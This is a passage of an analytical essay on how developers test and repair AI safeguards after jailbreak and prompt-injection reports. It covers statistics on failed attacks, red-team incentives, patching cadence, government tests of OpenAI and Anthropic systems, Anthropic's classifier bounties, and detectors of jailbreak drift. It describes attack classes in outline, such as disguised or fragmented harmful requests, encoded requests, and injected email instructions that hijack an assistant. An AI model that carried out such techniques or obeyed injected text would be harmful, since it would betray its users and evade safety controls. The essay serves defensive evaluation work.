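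Testing a fix that limits the assistant's permissions is closer to testing ordinary software. Testers can check directly whether the assistant can send mail while it reads a stranger's message, without trying thousands of wordings of an attack.

### How many failed attacks are enough?

Suppose the tester makes 20 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

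*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

An attack that works 14% of the time could therefore pass this test. For other numbers of attempts:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts.

Small success rates matter because attackers can try again. If an attack works 2% of the time, someone with 100 independent tries has a 1 − 0.98^100 = 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the attack fails in all 300 tests, its true success rate could be 1%, which would give the same attacker a 63% chance. How much this matters depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. A fraudster who sends hidden instructions to thousands of mailboxes loses almost nothing from each failure, but someone asking a chatbot about weapons may lose his account.

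All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in tests. Sending one message 20 times only measures how well that message works, and if a filter catches 20 paraphrases for the same reason, they are closer to one trial than to 20. A developer that reports 300 failed attacks should also report how many different approaches those attacks used.

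An average can also hide very different risks. A 2% success rate could mean that every message works one time in fifty, or that two messages in a hundred work every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of those two can reuse it until somebody blocks it.

Adaptive attackers break the assumption more seriously. After each refusal, they change whatever seems to have given them away, so their tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. The 87% figure could then be far too low. Running a fixed list of prompts more times doesn't correct for this, because the prompts don't change in response to refusals.

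### A fresh team that knows about the fix

Companies should employ testers who learn how a fix works and adapt their attacks to it. Held-out variants tend to resemble the original attack because they were derived from it, whereas a team that understands the fix can look for whatever it leaves out. If the company has started scanning the text of incoming emails, for example, the team will ask what else the assistant reads. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the nine image-recognition defences they examined by studying how each one worked and designing an attack to suit it.

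The researcher who reported the flaw would be very useful for the first two tests, but the testing team should also include people who don't share her habits. Everyone on the team needs a reason to try hard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and replacing those who do much worse than the rest. They would bar team members from owning shares in the developer, because shareholders might prefer a result that lets the product launch. The team should know at least as much about the safeguards as real attackers will, and have at least the same resources.

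A report that a red team found nothing means little unless readers know what resources the team had. If four people each spend a week with full details of the filter and find nothing, that is much better evidence that the filter works than if one person finds nothing in an afternoon without those details. A useful report would give the hours spent, the number of attempts, the team's access and the money at stake, so that readers can compare the team with the attackers they worry about.

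### When the developer repairs during the test

A test that attacks a frozen version of a system for a few days measures how hard the safeguards are to break, but not how fast the developer responds to a break. That speed matters a great deal if some jailbreaks will always get through. Clymer and colleagues include the response in their test. Their paper describes a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit) for a hypothetical developer that wants to stop novices from using its model to cause large-scale harm.

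Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a novice would need to know. Each member of the red team tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. During the test, the developer patches as it would after launch, adding newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updating the model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

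An invented example shows how much the patching schedule can matter. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can use three answers a day, so the project would take 20 days without safeguards. He takes two days to find a working jailbreak, and each one works until the next patch.

| Developer patches | Requests answered per jailbreak | Jailbreaks needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one day of use | 3 | 20 | 60 days |
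| After seven days of use | 21 | 3 | 26 days |

The safeguards are equally hard to break in both rows, but faster patching adds 34 days, which would make some people give up. Faster patching helps much less if the patches don't also work on variants, because the novice can then revive the old jailbreak with a small edit instead of spending two days finding a new one.

Testing makes patching look less effective than it is, because a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it to make every test request in an afternoon, before the daily patch. A real novice would spend most of his time on other parts of the project, and the jailbreak might have stopped working by the time he needed more answers. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch every 24 hours or after a red-teamer has obtained a set number of answers, whichever comes first. That number is the most a novice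 could use in a day, which is three in their example. The developer may not train on the red team's attempts in any other way, because that would tune the safeguards to those particular people.

When safeguards are strong, the red team might find only one jailbreak in a month. The developer then patches only once, which is very weak evidence of how well the next patch will work. To get more evidence from each jailbreak, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer edit it into, say, ten variants and give one to each of ten red-team members. Each member continues from their variant as a separate "what if" case, so the developer sees how patching performs ten times.

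This reduces the influence of luck, but the ten cases are not independent because they share an ancestor. They show how well the developer handles that kind of jailbreak, but may show much less about a new kind. The developer also has to know about a jailbreak before responding to it. In the paper, the developer finds jailbreaks through output classifiers, public reports and a bounty. A jailbreak that all three miss will keep working, however often the developer patches.

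After launch, the hypothetical developer keeps the red team working and gives itself a month to respond if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. It can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so responding within a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they chose the one-month period arbitrarily.

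They also accept that this approach doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests. With the email assistant, for example, the first victim loses the invoice as soon as the assistant reads the message, and a patch the next morning can protect only people who haven't yet received such a message.

### What the fix refuses by mistake

An assistant that refuses to read any email would pass the first three tests. The fourth test uses harmless requests to catch fixes that work by making the product useless, and its result depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. Summarising a newsletter is too easy. The tester should include real delivery notices and messages in which the user's own accountant asks for an invoice, since a clumsy filter will block these.

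*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to training. It describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, updates its guardrail, a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. When Sangfor trains the guardrail to block requests for help with gambling, it also includes harmless requests on the same subject, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. If the harmless examples were about other subjects, the guardrail could learn to block the whole topic.

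Even a filter with a low error rate can block more harmless messages than attacks, because harmless messages are far more common. If a service receives a million messages a day and 1,000 are attacks, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will stop about 10,000 of them a day, ten times the number of attacks. At 0.1%, it will stop about 1,000. As in the calculation for failed attacks, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 harmless messages and finding none wrongly blocked.

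She should also run the same requests on the old version, since it probably refused some of them already. Similarly, Iranmanesh and colleagues count a failed test against a software repair only if the original program passes it.

### Keeping the fix current

All four results describe the system on the day of the test, and a developer that updates its model every month could undo a fix without noticing. It should keep every successful attack and replay them all before each release, as 0DIN does with its catalogue, along with some new variants. Afonso and colleagues found that 45% of the Node.js advisories from the first seven months of 2026 concerned a type of flaw that the same package had already patched. Replaying the old exploits could easily have missed these flaws, which weren't necessarily the same bugs returning. Closer scrutiny of popular packages may explain some of the rise.

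Fixes can also become less effective when the model stays the same, because attackers change their methods. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

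*Rapid Response* (2024) assumed that some jailbreaks would get through and proposed using a few observed examples to block similar ones. Its method uses a model to generate many more jailbreaks like those examples, then trains a filter on them. In the benchmark, this greatly reduced the success of both the observed kinds of jailbreak and some unfamiliar ones, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

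Piet and colleagues also tested retraining without human labelling. Each week, they retrained the detector on its own labels for the new messages. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the detector they did not retrain. It did as well as one retrained every week on correct labels.

That is an impressive result, but the conditions were favourable. The team assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the team sampled repeatedly according to their popularity and combined with different harmful requests. This is fairly realistic for casual users, who do copy popular jailbreaks, but catching an attacker who writes a new one each time is much harder. Retraining also barely helped when the team started with one week of labelled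 data. With monthly retraining, the detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 4.5% without retraining.

The main weakness is that the detector learns from its own labels, so it can't learn from attacks it has labelled harmless. When tested on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other.

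For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that detects attacks by their effect on the model. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It raises more false alarms than the retrained detector and works only after the model has answered, so they suggest using it to flag new attacks for human analysts.

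Sangfor now does something similar with live customers. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and retrain the guardrail. Ming and colleagues report that this takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. That would just about meet the daily schedule in the misuse safety case, but the measured time appears to start when staff confirm the threat, which may be long after attackers begin to use it. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over. Some of the authors work for Sangfor, and the count depends on the company's own standard for when an update is ready.

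Other defences look for new attacks in published research. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak papers weekly or monthly, as the user chooses, and summarises each attack for its detector. The system can't learn from a jailbreak that a non-disclosure agreement keeps unpublished.

A developer also needs to know when to retest between updates. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that compares recent attacks with the kinds the developer already knows. If they don't match any known kind, the developer can investigate or recalibrate its filters. The alarm doesn't check whether the new attacks succeeded, so somebody still has to test them on the model.

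## Finding out whether reported flaws get fixed

A developer that ran all five tests and kept the results would know which of its reported flaws it had fixed. Everyone else must rely on what developers and researchers choose to publish. To show that a report led to a lasting fix, the public record would need to include the report, a change the developer made because of it, and later attacks on the changed system, including some after the next model update. Hardly any case meets that standard, and those that come closest mostly involve government testers, who earn no bounty.

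### Government reports and what followed

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the government, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

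The link between the report and the fix is very clear here, but it is less clear what the fix consisted of. The two flaws were traditional software vulnerabilities, which engineers can usually patch, and patching them could have broken the attack chain without making the agent any harder to hijack. OpenAI mentions no later test of the fix. A bounty programme might also have missed this attack, because a reviewer who wanted proof of impact would have had good reason to reject the two flaws when CAISI first found them.

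The UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI for longer, from May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The Institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. They met about once a week, and the Institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against the jailbreaks the Institute had found.

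According to OpenAI, the Institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. Few published fixes have faced repeated attacks from people who know how the safeguards work. But the Institute's verdict covers the whole system, so it doesn't show which individual fixes worked. OpenAI also doesn't say how many reports led to a change, and a few may have led to none.

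OpenAI gave the testers versions of the model with some guardrails removed, prototypes, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that this help let the testers find failures that an ordinary attacker would struggle to reach, so some of the fixes may have addressed flaws that hardly anyone could have exploited.

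Anthropic published its own account on the same day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes' tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that stop Claude from helping with weapons. Anthropic lists five kinds of finding:

- It patched prompt injections that had got past early classifiers.
- After a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.
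- It improved its detection of encoded requests.
- It improved its filters after attacks that broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces.
- It was still using a jailbreak that an automated system had refined to improve the safeguards.

The restructuring is the most encouraging of these repairs because Anthropic, under no deadline, chose the deeper repair instead of just blocking one example. The company gives no test results in that post for any of the repairs.

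NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details, so its confirmation adds limited support. Davies, one of the testers, provides better support in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK institute. He says the team found and reported attacks and worked with both companies to fix "a number of" them.

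Amazon's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 also led to a fix, and Anthropic publicly links the two. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, but that figure doesn't cover new variants. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same software vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests, and Anthropic regards the behaviour in the report as routine defensive work. But if the flaw had been serious, passing requests to another capable model would have been a poor fix.

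| Report | Repair that the developer ties to it | Later attacks on the repair |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Fix within one business day | None published |
| UK institute on OpenAI's biology safeguards | Changes to product, enforcement and classifiers | Several rounds by the Institute, with an overall verdict only |
| Both institutes on Anthropic's classifiers | A patch, a redesign and several improvements | Continued testing, with no results for each flaw |
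| Amazon on Fable 5 | New classifier | Anthropic's figure for the reported technique |

None of the four developers' accounts includes a test of the same repair after a later model update.

### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of its classifiers, so its campaigns are the best place to look for a bounty that led to a fix. For the first campaign, it invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers* that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% interval 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

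One report did seem to succeed. The classifier had caught the harmful answer, but a software error let the participant keep receiving text for a while afterwards. This prototype also refused many harmless requests, so some of its strength came from refusals that would have made it less useful to customers.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge to get past its classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The classifiers held for five days. In the last two days, four entrants got past them on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. On the third day, Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and it paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

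Anthropic deliberately didn't change the classifiers during the challenge, so the result doesn't show how quickly it could have fixed them. The challenge was easier than a real attack in another way, because entrants got automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out by following the instructions.

The successful entrants used several kinds of attack, including some that disguised harmful text. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, named disguised answers and requests scattered in pieces through harmless material as the two main weaknesses in that generation of classifiers. One classifier had read only the user's message and another only the model's answer, so a disguised answer could seem harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with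 a single classifier that reads the question and answer together, then developed two versions that need less compute. Anthropic ran a bounty on each design, with top prizes between $25,000 and $35,000.

| Design | Serious breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
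| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A break counted as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final version adds 3.5% of the computing cost that the oldest design added, so Anthropic has little reason to switch it off to save money.

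These campaigns come closer than any other public example to a full cycle of repair. People competed for money to break the classifiers, engineers redesigned them to handle the kinds of attack that had worked, and Anthropic then paid people to attack the new designs. This is good evidence that paying for breaks can lead to repair. But any link between a particular prize-winner and the redesign is a guess, because Cunningham and colleagues credit further testing with exposing the two weaknesses and don't trace them to individual reports.

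The fall in the break rate is also less certain than it looks. If the final version had been exactly as easy to break as the oldest, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been about 12%. Pooling the three newer designs gives eight breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. But this calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, which they probably weren't.

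Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two designs. It replaced half of the questions, showed entrants sample questions with marking criteria, raised the top prize, and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Only four of the 13 early breaks worked on all eight questions, so lower rewards for partial breaks could have reduced the count even if the classifiers had not improved. The bigger top prize and clearer guidance should have had the opposite effect, which makes it hard to say whether the changes raised or lowered the count overall. The classifiers were also protecting different models.

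The bounties missed some attacks. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have thought the system was stronger than it was.

A count of breaks also doesn't measure how useful each break was to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind that got past the old classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, so an attacker who got through would have received worse answers. A change that forces attackers to use methods like these reduces the harm they can do, even if the number of breaks stays the same.

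### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute uses a different measure, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the older system and more than seven hours from the newer one, roughly 40 times as long.

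The Institute doesn't name the two systems, and they may come from different developers, so the 40-fold increase isn't necessarily a before-and-after measurement of one product. The two times also measure different kinds of work. The testers used an attack that was already public against the older system, but had to invent one for the newer system. If the older system's developer had blocked the public attack, the testers would have had to invent one there too, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. Some of the increase, perhaps most of it, could therefore come from blocking attacks that people already knew about. The figure would then support acting on reports, though rather indirectly.

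Outside biology, the improvement is much smaller. Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. This may be partly because fewer legitimate requests resemble biological misuse, so a strict filter annoys fewer customers. But the Institute also finds that safeguards depend mostly on how much a company invests in them and where it decides to use them, so a developer that can protect one subject this much better has presumably chosen to protect the others less.

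Safeguards also differ between companies. In July 2026, the testing organisation FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions to find out how much it would cost to reliably get each one to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost less than $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that the testers did not break the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

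The two models that withstood the tests come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. This comparison is weak evidence that taking reports makes models safer, because it covers only four models and Gleave runs the organisation that tested them. A company that cares enough to open a reporting channel probably also spends more on classifiers, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

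### Known attacks that kept working

The best-known complaint about ignored reports comes from Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *Dark LLMs*, they found that a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models, and they developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly every model they tried. They then reported it to several providers through official channels, including bug bounties. Several never replied, and others answered that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounty and suggested a different channel.

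Fire and colleagues don't name the providers, say how many they contacted, or report retesting the models. Their account is therefore evidence of how companies answer reports, but not of whether they fix the flaws. A company can leave an email unanswered and still train its next model against the attack. The refusals are believable because they match exclusions in several companies' published rules.

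The Reddit post is stronger evidence of neglect. Seven months is a long time for a public attack to keep working, and the Institute also relied on something already public when it broke another system in ten minutes. Some developers seem to have left well-known attacks unblocked. But nobody has shown that those developers had received a report of the Reddit attack, so they may have failed to look for flaws rather than failed to act on reports.

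Acting on a report may not help much when people can download the model. Fire and colleagues point out that no update can reach a copy saved on somebody's laptop. The developer can fix the flaw in the next version, but existing copies stay vulnerable.

The failure described in Guan's report on Anthropic's GitHub agent is better documented, because the payment, the narrow repair and a later break of the same agent are all on record, but it involves only one product.

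### Why surviving attacks prove little

The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. This could happen even if developers fixed every flaw reported to them, so it doesn't prove that they leave reported flaws unfixed.

Suppose the email company receives valid reports of 50 flaws in a year and fixes them all, including close variants. A skilled tester then spends a week looking for another and finds one. She would also have found one if the company had ignored all 50 reports. Her success shows that the assistant is still vulnerable, which customers need to know, but it hardly helps anyone tell a diligent company from a negligent one. To do that, she would have to replay the 50 old attacks, or at least compare how long she needed to find a flaw each year.

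Even the time she needs to break the assistant is an imperfect measure of how much its defences have improved, because testers improve too. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If she needed a day in both years, the company may have made large improvements that her better methods cancelled out.

### Did the reports cause the improvement?

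Improvements are just as hard to interpret. Davies argues that safeguards got stronger through effort and investment, not because models became more capable. To check this, the Institute compared how well attacks from a public contest it had run with Gray Swan worked on different models. A model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted the attacks. This makes greater capability an unlikely explanation for the improvement, at least for attacks on agents.

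Effort, however, can mean building new classifiers without any outside input or repairing the flaws that outsiders find. The Institute credits both, citing extra layers of training and monitoring as well as more work on finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. OpenAI's biology safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns besides the Institute's work. Nobody outside the company could tell which testing led to which improvement.

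Developers also find flaws themselves, as OpenAI did with its Atlas browser, and the company would presumably have found some of the Institute's dozen or so flaws in time. The value of a report therefore depends on how much sooner or better the flaw was fixed than it would have been without the report. A report adds very little if OpenAI would have found the flaw a week later. CAISI's report on its ChatGPT Agent attack was probably very valuable, because the attack took an unusual mix of skills.

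Sometimes it makes no sense to divide the credit between the people who found a flaw and the people who fixed it. The disguised jailbreak would have achieved nothing if it hadn't led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, and that took engineers who might otherwise have worked on something else. A report can be valuable because it changes what a company spends money on.

The public record is also biased by what people choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic decided which government findings to describe, and nothing obliged them to mention a report that led to no fix. Outside researchers have the opposite bias, because an ignored report makes a better story than one that was promptly fixed. Someone whose report to a private bounty led to an excellent fix may have signed an agreement that bars her from disclosing it. Counting published successes and failures would therefore be misleading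 even if there were many more of them.

The government cases also provide no evidence for paying for reports in particular. The institutes' staff had salaries, unusual access and regular meetings with the engineers. A bounty researcher usually has none of these, so a developer that fixes flaws within days when the Institute reports them could still neglect the flaws she reports.

### Records that would settle it

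There seems to be no public dataset that follows reports about AI systems from submission to retest. Developers publish only parts of this information. Google's figure of about one mitigation for every six AI reports in its first year is the closest thing to a fix rate, but it doesn't show whether the mitigations lasted. OpenAI gives the repair time for CAISI's attack but not for any of the Institute's reports. Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws it reports to open-source projects, so it can evidently keep such a count, but its account of the government tests has no similar figures for flaws in its own models.

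A useful record would contain the following for each report:

- when it arrived, and whether the developer already knew about the flaw
- how often the attack worked at that point, and how useful the results were
- whether the developer accepted the report, and its reason if not
- what it changed in response, and when
- how often the original attack and some new variants worked at fixed intervals, and after each model update

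Most of this information should already exist in the developer's triage system and test logs. The developer could publish the median time to a first mitigation and the share of reported attacks that still failed six months later, with separate figures for jailbreaks, injections and ordinary software flaws. This wouldn't require publishing any of the attacks.

The fix rate has to include rejected reports. If a company receives 100 reports of working attacks and fixes 30, its fix rate is 30%. If it declares 50 of the unfixed ones out of scope and leaves them out, the rate rises to 60% without any more fixes. The reports that Fire and colleagues sent would disappear from the statistics this way. Somebody should therefore also rerun a sample of the rejected attacks.

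Companies and researchers would still disagree about which reports to count. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Until companies use a common severity scale, such as the one Anthropic has drafted, a developer may also have a high fix rate just because the flaws reported to it were easier to fix.

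Good records would show whether reported flaws disappear, but finding out whether the reports caused this requires a comparison with similar flaws that nobody reported. Suppose a tester finds 40 injections that work on the email assistant. She reports 20 of them, chosen at random, withholds the other 20 for three months, and then tries all 40 again.

| | Worked at the start | Still work after three months |
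|---|---|---|
| Reported | 20 | 4 |
| Not reported | 20 | 12 |

The reports account for about eight repairs. Of the 20 reported attacks, 16 stopped working, but so did eight of the 20 unreported ones, because of general improvements to the assistant. Looking only at the reported attacks would double the estimate. The estimate is rough because the groups are small. The difference between them is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 68, so a real study would need several times as many attacks.

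The comparison could also understate what reports achieve. If the company responds to one report by limiting the assistant's permissions, that change will also stop many of the unreported attacks, and this effect of the report will look like general improvement. The tester could reduce the problem by sorting the attacks into families, then reporting some families in full and withholding the others.

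Withholding reports leaves users exposed, so testers should not withhold a report of an attack that could help someone build a weapon. For less dangerous flaws, the tester could shorten the delay to a few weeks. The developer could also run the study on flaws its own staff find, as long as the engineers who fix them see only half at first.

Outsiders can compare how companies respond, without any withholding, by sending them all the same report at once. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson did this in 2021 with Trojan Source, a text-encoding flaw that can make code look different to a human reviewer from what the computer runs. It affected most of the tools programmers use to write and store code. *Talking Trojan* (2022) treats the disclosure as a natural experiment. It compares companies with non-profits, and organisations that handled reports themselves with those that had outsourced the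 job. It also compares the response to Trojan Source with the response to a similar attack on language-processing systems. The CERT Coordination Center's joint notices about jailbreaks would allow the same kind of comparison today if somebody retested every affected service a few months later.

0DIN may be better placed than anyone to do this, since it already reruns the attacks in its catalogue against new models. If it published when the developer learned of each attack and which later models the attack still worked on, readers could see how long reported jailbreaks keep working on each company's models. They would still need the developers' own records to find out why an attack had stopped working.

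## Paying for fixes directly

Without those records, nobody can say how often a bounty payment leads to a repair. Some organisations have paid for the repair itself. Most of their experience comes from ordinary software, where maintainers can accept a patch and anyone can test it, but at least one contest has paid people to defend language models.

### Google's Patch Rewards

In 2013, Google considered a bug bounty for open-source software but decided that it could "easily backfire". The Next Web (2013) reports that Google expected spurious reports to overwhelm the volunteers who often maintain such software. According to ITPro's *Google launches open source bug bounty programme*, Google also argued that fixing a problem often takes more effort than finding it. So it offered money for improvements to the code instead. According to Dark Reading's *Google To Reward Fixes For Open Source Software*,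 the first rewards ranged from $500 to $3,133.70, and contributors qualified once a project's maintainers had merged their patch.

The 2025 version of Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* adds a waiting period. After a project's maintainers accept a patch, the contributor waits a month to see whether they undo it, then applies to Google for a reward. A panel judges how complex and useful the patch is. In the most important projects, a complicated change that almost certainly prevents major vulnerabilities earns $15,000, and a worthwhile one-line change earns $500. Maintainers can claim rewards for their own patches. Google asks contributors to submit no more than three patches a month.

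Google gives little weight to patches that fix a single bug, and considers them case by case. It prefers changes that prevent a whole class of mistakes or limit the damage they can do. Google's *Patch Rewards* lists, as one example, $10,000 for a sandbox in Struts, a framework for building websites. A comparable change for AI would be to limit what an email assistant may do while it reads a stranger's message, but few AI bounties pay for this kind of protection.

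The month's wait is a weak test, though. If the maintainers haven't removed the patch by then, that is some evidence that it broke nothing important, but nobody has to attack the patched code. The contributor also carries all the risk, because she does the work first and Google won't intervene if the maintainers don't want it. Google tried to address this by offering some money in advance from January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces revamp of its Patch Rewards program for open-source security* (2019). But its upfront subsidies for security work have been closed to new nominations since December 2024, according to its list of reward schemes.

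### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs with money from software companies, pays researchers who find flaws in open-source projects. Under the programme's terms, researchers report a flaw to the maintainers first and can claim a reward only after the maintainers have fixed it and published an advisory or a CVE. The researcher then receives 80% of the money, and the project that fixed the flaw receives 20%.

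Unlike the AI bounties, this programme pays only for flaws that get fixed, so researchers have good reason to write reports that maintainers can act on, or even to send them a patch. But the rule works only if someone other than the maintainers supplies the money. If the email company paid only for flaws it had fixed, it could avoid paying by leaving them unfixed.

The maintainers' share looks too small for the work. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* puts the total paid to researchers since 2012 at more than $1.5 million. If the 80/20 split had applied throughout, all the projects together would have received roughly $375,000 in 14 years. Daniel Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that each report to curl requires him to check the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared,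 write an advisory and correspond with everyone involved. He was describing a period when a large number of unusually good reports took up almost all his working days. Better triage wouldn't have helped him much, because most of the work comes after he has confirmed that a report is right.

HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March 2026. It said that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them, and that it would reconsider the incentives. Node.js had relied on the programme's funding since 2016 and paused its own bounty as a result, according to its post *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The Internet Bug Bounty was still closed in May, when HackerOne said it was evaluating adjustments (Blizine, 2026).

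This is the clearest case of an organiser saying that its programme paid for more findings than anyone could fix. However, the maintainers were volunteers, and an AI company can hire more engineers. The case also doesn't show that paying maintainers is futile, because they received only a fifth of each reward, which was never likely to buy much of their time.

### The BlueHat Prize

Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, announced in 2011, offered $200,000 for the best new way to stop attackers from exploiting memory errors, a large class of software bugs, regardless of which bug they used. Entrants didn't have to find a flaw. Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student at Columbia University, won in 2012 with kBouncer, which checks for signs that an attacker is chaining together fragments of a program's own code. Ivan Fratric won the $50,000 second prize for a related defence, and Microsoft built his ideas into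 a free security tool for Windows.

So a prize can bring in a defence from outside and get it to users. But in 2014 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how an attacker could get around kBouncer. The prize had gone to a design that looked strong in 2012, and none of the money depended on how long the defence kept working.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest experiment in paying for fixes was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. It was a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on real programs in which the organisers had planted flaws.

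Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, set out the scoring. These are the most points a team could earn for one flaw:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves the flaw exists | 2 |
| A patch that removes it and keeps the program working | 6 |
| A correct verdict on a security alert from the organisers | 1 |
| Correctly linking these items to each other | 4, or 7 if there was an alert |

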